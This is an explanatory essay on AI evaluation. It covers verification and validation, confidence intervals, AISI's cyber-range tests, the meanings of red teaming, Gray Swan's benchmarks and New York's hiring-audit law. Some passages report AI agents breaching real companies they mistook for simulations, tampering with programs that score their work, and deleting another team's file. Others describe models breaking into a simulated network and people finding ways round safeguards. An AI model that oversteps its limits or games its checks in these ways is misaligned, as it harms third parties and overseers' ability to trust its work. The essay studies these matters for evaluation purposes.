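ISO 9000, the vocabulary of the quality-management standards, defines two further terms that engineers often pair with evaluation. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a thing meets specified requirements. Validation confirms that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A thermometer that is accurate to within a tenth of a degree, as its specification requires, passes verification, but it may still fail validation for a ward of premature babies if nurses can't read the display in dim light.

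Other groups use "verification" and "validation" differently. Machine-learning researchers use "validation data" to mean examples held back from training to help choose between versions of a model, which has nothing to do with a customer's intended use. In ISO/IEC's own conformity vocabulary, verification checks whether claims about what has already happened are true, and validation checks whether claims about future use are plausible. Schwartz and colleagues list two typical questions for "verification and validation": whether a system produces video to its users' specifications, and whether it classifies outputs as its vendor claims. Under ISO 9000, both look like verification. They put the question of whether text summaries are valuable to users, which is closer to validation, under "testing and evaluation".

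Verification depends on the quality of the specification. Benbouzid and colleagues use "compliance testing" to mean checking for discrepancies between what developers specified and what they built. They say such testing can miss poorly chosen performance measures, such as those in COMPAS, software that US courts have used to predict reoffending. One of their pilot audits examined a program that gave engineers a ranked list of recommended settings for a safety component to choose from. They advised the company to write down what performance it would accept, because verification would require this. They also suggested shuffling the list to see whether engineers followed the top recommendation even when a better one was lower down. That would be a step towards validation, since it would test the program together with the people who use it.

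Neither verification nor validation fits a general-purpose model well. The same model may write software, tutor children and draft legal letters, so its developer can't list every use or state requirements for each. Some developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but testers must each decide what counts as meeting a requirement to be "helpful". Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers, so success on tested inputs is weaker evidence about untested ones than it would be for a thermometer. Burden and colleagues found that TEVV work mostly concerned areas such as autonomous driving. It can provide strong guarantees, but only to people who understand how the system works, and nobody yet understands general-purpose models well enough. Evaluators can still verify one narrow requirement or validate one product for one use, but they can't extend either result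 to everything else the model does.

### A chatbot that scores 92 per cent

Suppose a medical chatbot answers 460 of 500 test questions correctly, or 92 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary between random sets of questions, is √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 500), or about 1.2 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.4 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 89.6 to 94.4 per cent.

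As a benchmark result, this means the chatbot would probably score in that range on a much larger set of similar questions. If a rival scored 90 per cent on a different set of 500, chance could easily explain the gap. Carro and colleagues recommend reporting such intervals, but an interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is an inference about capability rather than a direct measurement of it, and that this inference assumes some theory of what it means to be capable. They show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions.

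The calculation above assumes that the 500 questions are independent. Suppose instead that there are five questions on each of 100 patient histories, and that the chatbot tends to get all five right or all five wrong. If the correlation between answers about the same patient is 0.5, the interval widens to about 88 to 96 per cent. If the questions had leaked into the chatbot's training data, the result would be unreliable whatever the interval.

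Verification needs a specification, so suppose that the contract requires the chatbot to answer at least 90 per cent of questions correctly. If this applies only to these 500 questions, the chatbot passes with ten answers to spare, and sampling error is irrelevant. If it applies to all questions of this kind, the evidence is weaker, because the interval extends below 90 per cent. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent would get 460 or more right about one time in thirteen. The bottom of the interval would have been just above 90 per cent if the chatbot had answered two more questions correctly, or had scored the same 92 per cent on a little over 700 questions. The parties should therefore agree beforehand whether the score itself or the bottom of the interval has to reach 90 per cent.

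For validation, a hospital has to consider how it would use the chatbot. Suppose night nurses on a children's ward would use it to check doses. If only 50 of the 500 questions concerned children's doses and the chatbot got 35 of them right, it scored 70 per cent on the relevant questions, with an interval from about 57 to 83. Its score of over 94 per cent on the other 450 questions would not tell the hospital how well it checks children's doses. Even a perfect score on the 50 would not show whether tired nurses phrase their questions clearly, notice a wrong answer or know when to call a doctor.

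A trial on the ward could answer some of this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state a trial's finding together with its population, comparison and period. Here is an invented example for this hospital: "Among night nurses on the children's ward, assignment to the chatbot raised the share of correct dosing decisions by 4 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1 to 7), compared with the printed guide, from January to March." This finding is much narrower than "92 per cent accurate" but much closer to what the hospital needs to know.

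### A simulated company network

The conditions of a test can limit what it can show as much as the number of questions does. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network for testing attacks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has strong security controls and, unlike some earlier ranges, no route that its builders deliberately left open. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

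OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, with no human help. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

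AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect performance where safeguards are active, as in the public product. Switching them off was reasonable for a capability evaluation. In its *Incident Report*, AISI explains that it tests under deliberately permissive conditions to learn what models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. The results show what someone might achieve if they got round the safeguards, but not how hard getting round them would be.

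Two other conditions made the attack easier. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The first condition would also hold at a business with no security staff, but not at a bank that monitors its network around the clock. The effect of the mistake is harder to judge, because we can't tell from the successful runs alone how the model would have done without it.

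Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent. More importantly, all twelve runs took place on one network, Zero Energy. They show that the model can reliably defeat that network, but only tests on other networks could show how often it would defeat hardened networks in general.

AISI has also tried models on a real system. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to look for mistakes in a staging copy of its own cloud platform. They found a flaw that would have let attackers impersonate other users, and AISI fixed it. Because staff and models worked together, the exercise couldn't produce a success rate for any model acting alone.

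AISI said that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. A model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The Zero Energy results are strong evidence that the models can attack hardened targets, if a simulated network counts as one, but much weaker evidence that they can find and exploit flaws in many real systems.

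The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives success rates of 63 per cent on "Easy" challenges, 30 per cent on "Medium", 39 per cent on "Hard" and zero on "Elite". The model did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels don't match how difficult the challenges were for it. Irregular's results are compatible with AISI's because Irregular tested whether the model could find new flaws in real products, while AISI tested whether it could find a way through one company's network. But a reader who saw only one of the two reports could conclude that GPT-6 Astra always succeeds, or that the hardest targets are still beyond it, depending on which report they read.

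## What counts as red teaming

A red team is a group that an organisation asks to act as its opponent. Military planners, security engineers and AI developers all use red teams, but for very different work. Suppose a bank is planning an assistant that answers customers' questions and moves money between their accounts. A military-style red team would argue against the plan, perhaps before anyone had written any code. A cybersecurity red team would try to steal the money by whatever route was easiest. An AI red team would usually type messages to the assistant to see whether it gave a harmful reply.

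### Military red teams

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces represented Prussia's forces and red pieces the enemy's. By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). In such war games, the red players choose moves that the real enemy might make, and the planners learn where their plan fails.

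Other military red teams attack the planners' reasoning. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, included devil's advocates in its definition. Its report *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* says that all red teams challenge an organisation's norms. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts had agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. Israeli intelligence later set up a unit to argue against whatever view prevailed. At Fort Leavenworth, the US Army has taught officers similar techniques, such as questioning assumptions and looking at a plan from other people's perspectives.

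At the bank, such a team might start by listing what has to be true for the assistant to be a good idea, for instance that customers will notice a mistaken transfer within a day. It would then make the best case that each assumption is false. The managers would receive arguments they could accept or reject, but no failure rate.

### Cybersecurity red teams

The US National Security Agency pioneered red teams for computer security in the 1980s. One of the better-documented teams began work in 1996 at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works mainly on nuclear weapons. In the course *Red Teaming for Program Managers*, Robbins, Clem and colleagues (2007) defined red teaming as authorised, adversary-based assessment for defensive purposes. "Adversary-based" means that the team takes account of a particular attacker's goals, knowledge, skills and tools. They told managers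 always to ask "Secure from whom?"

Sandia National Laboratories' 2000 news release *Keep telling yourself* describes how its red team worked. Each exercise involved three to eight people and lasted from a week to five months. The team asked a client's executives about their "worst nightmares" to find out what most needed protecting, then chose an attacker to imitate. Their favourite was a cyberterrorist who doesn't want to be caught, so looks for places that people forget to defend. They used only publicly known techniques, and sometimes told the client in advance how and when they would attack. Afterwards they compared notes on where they had attacked and how long each defence had lasted, and went through the results with the client.

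Over two years, the team broke into or devised a successful mock attack on all 35 systems it examined. Its members said the point was to keep good data, not to keep score. Because the team succeeded every time, its record couldn't be used to tell careful clients from careless ones, but a client could use the route the attackers had taken. At the bank, an attacker might bypass the assistant entirely by ringing the help desk, pretending to be a customer and having a password reset.

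AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" from security engineers, who have never fully agreed on its meaning either. Sandia National Laboratories' *Assessment Choices*, a fact sheet for clients, says the field has "no common lexicon". It recommends a penetration test to clients who want to know whether and how someone can breach their security, and a red team assessment to those who face capable or adaptive adversaries and have a custom or critical system. But Sandia's *Red Teaming Quick Reference Sheet* (2017) lists penetration testing as one of eight types of red teaming. An article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's treated "red-teaming", "penetration testing" and "security testing" as names for the same basic idea.

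### Why a red team is not an audit

Sandia's red team also worked on systems that were still in development. In *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts* (1999), Wood and Duggan described its work on five research projects and argued that red teaming is especially useful at this stage, when designers can still make changes easily. They warned that red teaming "is not an audit". According to Feffer and colleagues, their concern was that people who treat it as an audit may share less information about possible vulnerabilities.

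Sandia National Laboratories says its red team assessors rely on a free exchange of information, in which a system's staff share documents and help them find as many attack paths as possible. An engineer who suspects that a login page is weak can save the team days by saying so. But if the engineer expects the report to count as a pass or a fail, it is safer to keep quiet. The red team may then find fewer weaknesses, and the system will look more secure than it is.

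Audits also depend on cooperation, but an auditor has a list of requirements and can notice when evidence for one is missing. A red team has no such list. Its report shows which attacks worked but gives no assurance about parts of the system the team never reached. Robbins and colleagues told managers that red teaming may not be the best choice if compliance testing or certification would be enough, or if they were "not prepared for an extreme answer".

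### AI red teams

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity, according to Majumdar and colleagues. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet. In a typical exercise, the organisers choose the harms to look for, such as abusive language or help with a crime, and give the testers access to a model. The testers write prompts, read the replies and record the harmful ones. The developer may then train the model to refuse similar requests or add a filter.

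Feffer and colleagues studied six early exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at DEF CON. They found three kinds of team. Some developers chose experts in fields such as medicine, law or national security. These teams had few limits on their time, and two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before the model was released. Experts sometimes also got a version of the model without its safeguards.

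Other organisers recruited a crowd, either from websites that pay people for small tasks or from the people attending an event, who typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harms that take longer to elicit may have gone untested. The remaining kind of team used language models to write the attacks and a classifier to judge the replies. These teams could send far more prompts, but the classifiers were trained on collections of offensive text and could detect only the kinds of offence in those collections. Developers have since taken automation further. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that OpenAI, for instance, has trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically for red teaming.

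The organisers published examples of harmful output from only three of the six exercises. Anthropic released a full set of 38,961 attacks from one of its exercises, while OpenAI and DeepMind released selected examples. Holding some results back is reasonable because a published attack can help the next attacker, but an outsider who sees no examples can't judge whether the testers looked for the harms that matter to them. Organisers can also withhold results for reasons other than security. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise run by NIST and the company Humane Intelligence, and found 139 new ways round the safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, NIST did not publish the results, reportedly for political reasons.

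All six exercises found harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. None led the developer to cancel a release. Developers instead proposed or made fixes, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the fixes had worked.

### How far practice diverged

The six exercises differed in their purpose, in the model or product under attack and its stage of development, in who attacked it and with what resources, and in what the developer did with the results. Many also lacked a precise threat model, a statement of who might attack or misuse the system, how, and why. One team investigated risks to national security, while others simply looked for "harmful" behaviour. Some early testers of Bing Chat called their work red teaming, but it was closer to open-ended exploration of what the model could do.

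Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that almost everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private data. Fourteen covered both, and two covered neither. In 20 papers people attacked the system by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI. In another 14, software kept altering a prompt until the system misbehaved, and in the remaining 28 the attacks targeted a specific part of the system or its training. Some researchers assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, while others assumed one who could tamper with the training data.

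The survey somewhat overstates how loosely researchers used the term, because Feffer and colleagues also searched for "jailbreak", and not everyone who writes about jailbreaks claims to be red teaming. The six exercises were not a representative sample, and the companies may have done more than they disclosed. But the public evidence still supports the paper's central complaint. A 2023 US executive order had made red teaming prominent in AI policy, but people could not tell from the term what a developer had done. Feffer and colleagues thought offering red teaming as an answer to every possible risk verged on "security theater".

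A later review compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which shares six of the review's seven authors, summarises the results by the stages of a red-team engagement.

| Stage | What the team does | 69 cyber papers | 99 AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-engagement | Agrees goals, limits and legal terms with the host | Some report it | None |
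| Scanning | Finds out which machines and services it can reach | Some report it | None |
| Vulnerability analysis | Works out which weaknesses are worth attacking | Some report it | None |
| Exploiting ordinary software | Uses a weakness in the software to get in | Some report it | None |
| Exploiting an AI component | Makes a model misbehave | None | All |

The two groups of papers hardly overlap. A product that received both kinds of red teaming could still have a security gap where the model connects to the ordinary software around it. For example, a hostile email might be able to make the bank's assistant call the payment system. However, the review covers what researchers wrote down, which may differ from what teams did. Someone who publishes a new jailbreak often has no host to agree terms with. That would explain the missing stages, but it would also mean that much of what researchers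 call AI red teaming is not an engagement as security engineers use the word.

Agreeing limits before a test has become more important as developers give AI agents real tools. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that in 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during cyber evaluations, and Claude models breached companies that they mistook for simulations. A written scope would show testers which machines to keep out of an agent's reach, though it would not stop the agent from going outside those limits.

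### What practitioners say they do

Published papers show little of the daily work inside companies. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did AI red teaming or closely related work, at technology companies, outsourcing firms, universities and government projects. Two at outsourcing firms described the job much as a security engineer would, as imitating hackers to find flaws in networks and systems. An employee of a technology company described it as testing how systems and users react. A risk-management expert compared it to content moderation done in advance.

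The job also varied with the employer's instructions. At one large social media company, four people tested a program that writes comments under users' posts, and each monitored a fixed list of keywords. They were not asked to discuss harms outside the lists. Many organisations tested just before release, when it was too late to change much of the design. In several, the same people attacked the system and recommended the fixes, although security teams traditionally leave defence to a separate "blue team".

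One red teamer recalled that managers at first enjoyed the team's invented weather disasters and thought of using them to promote the product. Later the managers became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the red teamer said. Wood and Duggan had worried that staff would hide weaknesses from a red team if they felt they were being graded. These managers seem to have treated the exercise as a contest and stopped it when the red team was winning.

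Ren and colleagues' interviews show that "red teamer" can mean a hacker, a moderator or a quality tester, even within one country's AI industry. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common each meaning is. Participants were also recruited through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

### Four views of what AI red teaming should be

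*From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming. Real attackers will exploit a weakness in either the model or the software around it, so a team that attacks only one of them isn't imitating a real attacker. Security teams also have things that AI red teams lack, such as rules of engagement, procedures for disclosing flaws, and well-maintained tools. They would have to adapt, because many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, whereas engineers can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines of code. But security teams have dealt with unfixable flaws before, for instance in computer processors, by putting other defences around them.

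Opponents of this view think AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. The argument about attackers is convincing for theft and sabotage, but weaker for harms that involve no attacker, such as bad medical advice in reply to an honest question. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* proposes that security teams consult psychologists or sociologists about such harms. This is sensible, but it amounts to admitting that the security engineers' own methods don't cover them.

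Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to be closer to the military tradition. They regard it as an exercise in critical thinking, which people in cybersecurity and then AI narrowed to finding ways to break things. They would still test models, but would also red team every stage of a system's life, from first idea to retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and who might suffer if the project succeeds. Lawyers, managers and ethicists would take part alongside engineers. Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* summarises a report with a similar outlook, which also calls for involving members of the public.

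This approach could catch mistakes that prompting would not reveal, such as building the bank's assistant for customers who would rather speak to a person. But it makes the claim "red teamed" even harder to check, because a company could truthfully use the term after a single meeting at which a lawyer raised objections.

Microsoft's AI red team takes a position between these two, testing whole products for both security flaws and harmful content. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, a member of the team, says in the Berkman Klein Center's *An Inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (2025) that AI red teaming resembles traditional cybersecurity in one important way: both must continually respond to threats that adapt. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a video-processing product in which the weakness was an outdated software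 component, not the AI model. A team that only typed prompts might have missed it. But because Microsoft's team starts from a product, it is less likely than Majumdar and colleagues' team to ask whether the company should build the product at all.

*AI Red Teaming*, which Spring and Bawa wrote for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2024, defines AI red teaming as "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". It treats red teaming as a subset of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for AI, which it considers part of TEVV for software. It argues that three problems often thought to make AI special also arise with other technology. The first is safety risk, since flawed software in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s. The second is the need for reliability in unexpected conditions, which designers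 of car brakes also face. The third is unpredictability, since changing a few bytes of input to ordinary software can sometimes give an attacker control of a machine.

These examples support the claim that AI testers should learn from software testers. They don't show that the same tests will work for AI, because brake designers can at least state what a brake should do. Oddly, the definition's requirement that red teaming be third-party also excludes the work of Microsoft's own team on Microsoft's products, along with most of the testing that AI developers call red teaming.

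### What 300 failed attacks can show

Whichever view a team takes, it often reports how many attacks it tried and how many worked. Suppose an attack on a chatbot succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and each try is independent of the others. The probability that it succeeds at least once in 300 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Someone who tries it only once will probably conclude that the safeguard works, even though a persistent attacker will probably get through.

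The calculation also works in reverse, if the sample is random. Suppose a tester picks 300 customer conversations at random and finds no harmful reply. The 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is just under 1 per cent. If the chatbot has a million conversations a day, a rate just under that bound would still mean almost 10,000 conversations with a harmful reply every day.

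Three hundred failed red-team attempts don't support such a bound, because red teamers choose attempts they think will work instead of picking them at random. Ordinary customers might therefore get harmful replies far less than 1 per cent of the time. But the team may also not have thought of an attack that works. For the same reason, 30 successes in 300 attempts would not mean that a tenth of customers will see something harmful.

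Red-team attempts are often not independent. Suppose one idea in a hundred always works against a chatbot and the other 99 never do. A tester who tries 300 different ideas, chosen at random from a very large supply, has about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works. A tester who picks one idea and tries it 300 times has a 1 per cent chance. Both could truthfully report "300 attempts, no successes", but the first has learned much more. And once somebody posts a working idea online, everyone who copies it will succeed. To interpret failed attempts, a reader needs to know how many different ideas the team tried, how skilled its members were and how long they had.

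### When red teaming becomes a benchmark

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on 17 safety tests. The company also runs public red-teaming competitions that supply attacks for its testing. In one competition, described in Gray Swan's *Latest News*, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least some of the time. The contestants were red teaming, at least in the AI developer's sense. It is less clear that Gray Swan is red teaming when it runs a fixed set of tests on each new model.

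Gray Swan calls the fixed sets benchmarks, which seems right, because red teaming becomes benchmarking when the testers stop adapting their attacks to the model they are testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking, partly because red teamers can discover kinds of harm that nobody has yet written a test for. Sandia's reference sheet seems to conflict with this, since its eight types of red teaming include "benchmarking", in which a red team uses a consistent, documented method to compare systems or measure progress. But Robbins and colleagues also advised managers not to use a red team where a static model, testbench or tool could do the job, and a computer can repeat attacks that people have already devised.

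Using a fixed set of attacks lets Gray Swan compare 54 models on its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, which would be impossible if a different team had attacked each model. The test estimates the chance that a safeguard breaks within one attempt, which was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 against GPT-6.2 Astra would have about an even chance of success. But attempts may well not be independent. If a few attacks nearly always work and the rest never do, an attacker who knows the right one needs only a single attempt. A fixed set also cannot show how a model would respond to attacks invented later.

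The tracker's test for cheating is a propensity evaluation, and it is even further from red teaming because it has no attacker. An AI agent receives an ordinary task, and the testers record whether it takes an improper shortcut, such as tampering with the program that scores its work. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

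GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8 per cent. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The low figure is harder to interpret because it is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 per cent. OpenAI could accurately say that its model had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, but not that a red team had tried and failed to make the model cheat.

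## New York City's bias audit law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use certain hiring software to obtain a "bias audit". It was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Most people in the earlier examples chose whether to call their work an audit, but here the city prescribes what the auditor must calculate, a comparison of how often a program favours people of each sex and race. The law is the best-documented case of one that made "audit" mean a single calculation.

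The bias audit was "a novel and, at the time, undefined concept" when the city enacted the law in late 2021, according to *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025). As head of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, Mayuga told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. The department settled the details in its rules after two rounds of public comment, and the law took effect in July 2023.

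### Whom the law covers and what it requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Such a tool must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three ways a tool can meet this test under the department's rules: the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that gives the tool's score the same weight as an interview can therefore fall outside the law, while one that relies on the same tool's score alone needs an audit.

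A covered employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Violations cost between $500 and $1,500 a day. The companies that build the tools have no duties under the law, mainly because many of them are outside the city's jurisdiction.

If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the proportion it selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. If it gives scores instead, the auditor calculates the proportion of each group that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, and must state how many people were left out because their sex or race is unknown. The auditor doesn't have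 to look at age, disability or pregnancy. These requirements are a minimum, and some auditors also review how a company manages its AI.

The law sets no passing score. An employer whose tool rejected every woman could publish an impact ratio of zero for women and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might well be breaking other laws. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb by which US federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The four-fifths rule isn't the legal test for discrimination.

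A certification body would hesitate to call this an audit, because the tool has no criterion to meet. It is closer to an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which an accountant reports factual findings without giving an opinion. Here, though, the city chose the procedures and the public can read the results.

### Working out an impact ratio

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The men's selection rate is 0.5 and the women's is 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. This just satisfies the four-fifths rule. With so few applicants, the gap could easily be due to chance.

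Suppose that another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. The audit would mention them but leave them out of the ratio. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) devised a way to show how much such applicants could change the ratio. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and another *x* applicants didn't state their sex, the group's selection rate could be as low as *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) or as high as (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). Both figures assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The low figure assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the high figure assumes that it selected them all. The table applies this to the women, keeping the men's rate at 0.5.

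| Assumption about the 50 applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All women, all rejected | 40 ÷ 150 = 0.27 | 0.53 |
| All women, all advanced | 90 ÷ 150 = 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Half women, all of these rejected | 40 ÷ 125 = 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Half women, all of these advanced | 65 ÷ 125 = 0.52 | 1.04 |

The women's ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 0.53 to 1.2. At 1.2, women would be the most favoured group, so under the city's definition their ratio would be 1 and the men's about 0.83. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. They recommend that auditors also publish how many of these applicants the tool advanced, which an employer usually knows even if it doesn't know their sex.

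Another weakness is that the calculation for tools that give scores ignores how far above the median people score. Suppose that 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, but the ten highest scorers are all men. If the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview, but the audit still shows an impact ratio of 1 for both groups.

### What 116 audits contained

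Gerchick and colleagues, who work at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, spent hundreds of hours looking for every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so they searched the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job as one audit, and compiled the results into a dataset. They also kept permanent copies of the reports, because some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address.

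They found that 53 per cent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. They contradict any general claim that the audits found no sign of bias. They don't show that half the tools discriminate, though, because an audit may contain dozens of ratios, and a small group can have a low one by chance.

More surprisingly, 54 per cent of the audits had a ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the city's formula divides by the highest rate. The formula left auditors some room for interpretation. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes meant that the comparison group didn't have the highest rate. The only other auditor with such ratios seems to have ignored groups below 2 per cent of the data when choosing the comparison group, but still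 reported their ratios.

In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and several audits lacked it for most applicants. Where the team could calculate bounds, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. The figure fell to 28 per cent if those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

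The rules let auditors use "test data" when an employer has too little data from real use, and about 16 per cent of the reports used it. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit could not show whether the hiring tool was biased. Even audits based on real applicants could be hard to interpret, because auditors may pool data from many employers without showing how much came from the employer that posted the report. Two of the tools detected possible cheating in job tests, so a high selection rate was bad for applicants, whereas it is usually good.

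The law doesn't require anyone to prove that hiring software is free of sexism or racism, but news outlets had led the public to expect that. When the law took effect, NBC News reported that companies would have to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", and Gizmodo described the law in similar terms. Some companies involved also overstated the results. The software vendor Sense wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

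### When no audit appears

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance* why nobody outside the other companies can tell whether they were breaking the law. In autumn 2023 they had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates.

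Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether the absence of an audit is a violation. They list seven possible explanations, only some of which are lawful. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, sent notices by email or post, or put the documents where few people would find them.

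Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer that published an audit attached a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered. The lawyer Reid Skibell said in a Law360 article that an employer can in effect "unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law doesn't apply. The sample came largely from employers that recruit Cornell University students, so it may not represent the city's whole job market, but any employer could use the same exemption.

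Null compliance also makes the published ratios a poor guide to hiring software in general. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. This is compatible with Gerchick and colleagues' 53 per cent because their figure counts audits with at least one low ratio, not individual ratios. But employers with bad results have a reason to keep them private, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year and point out that a federal lawsuit could cost much more. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before their study began, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

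### Who counts as an auditor

The law requires auditors to be independent, which mainly means having no financial stake in the employer or the tool. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and found little agreement on what else defines an auditor. Some helped clients prepare for an audit. Others did the calculations and wrote the report, advised clients on how to reduce bias, or certified that someone else had done an audit properly. Many offered more than one of these services.

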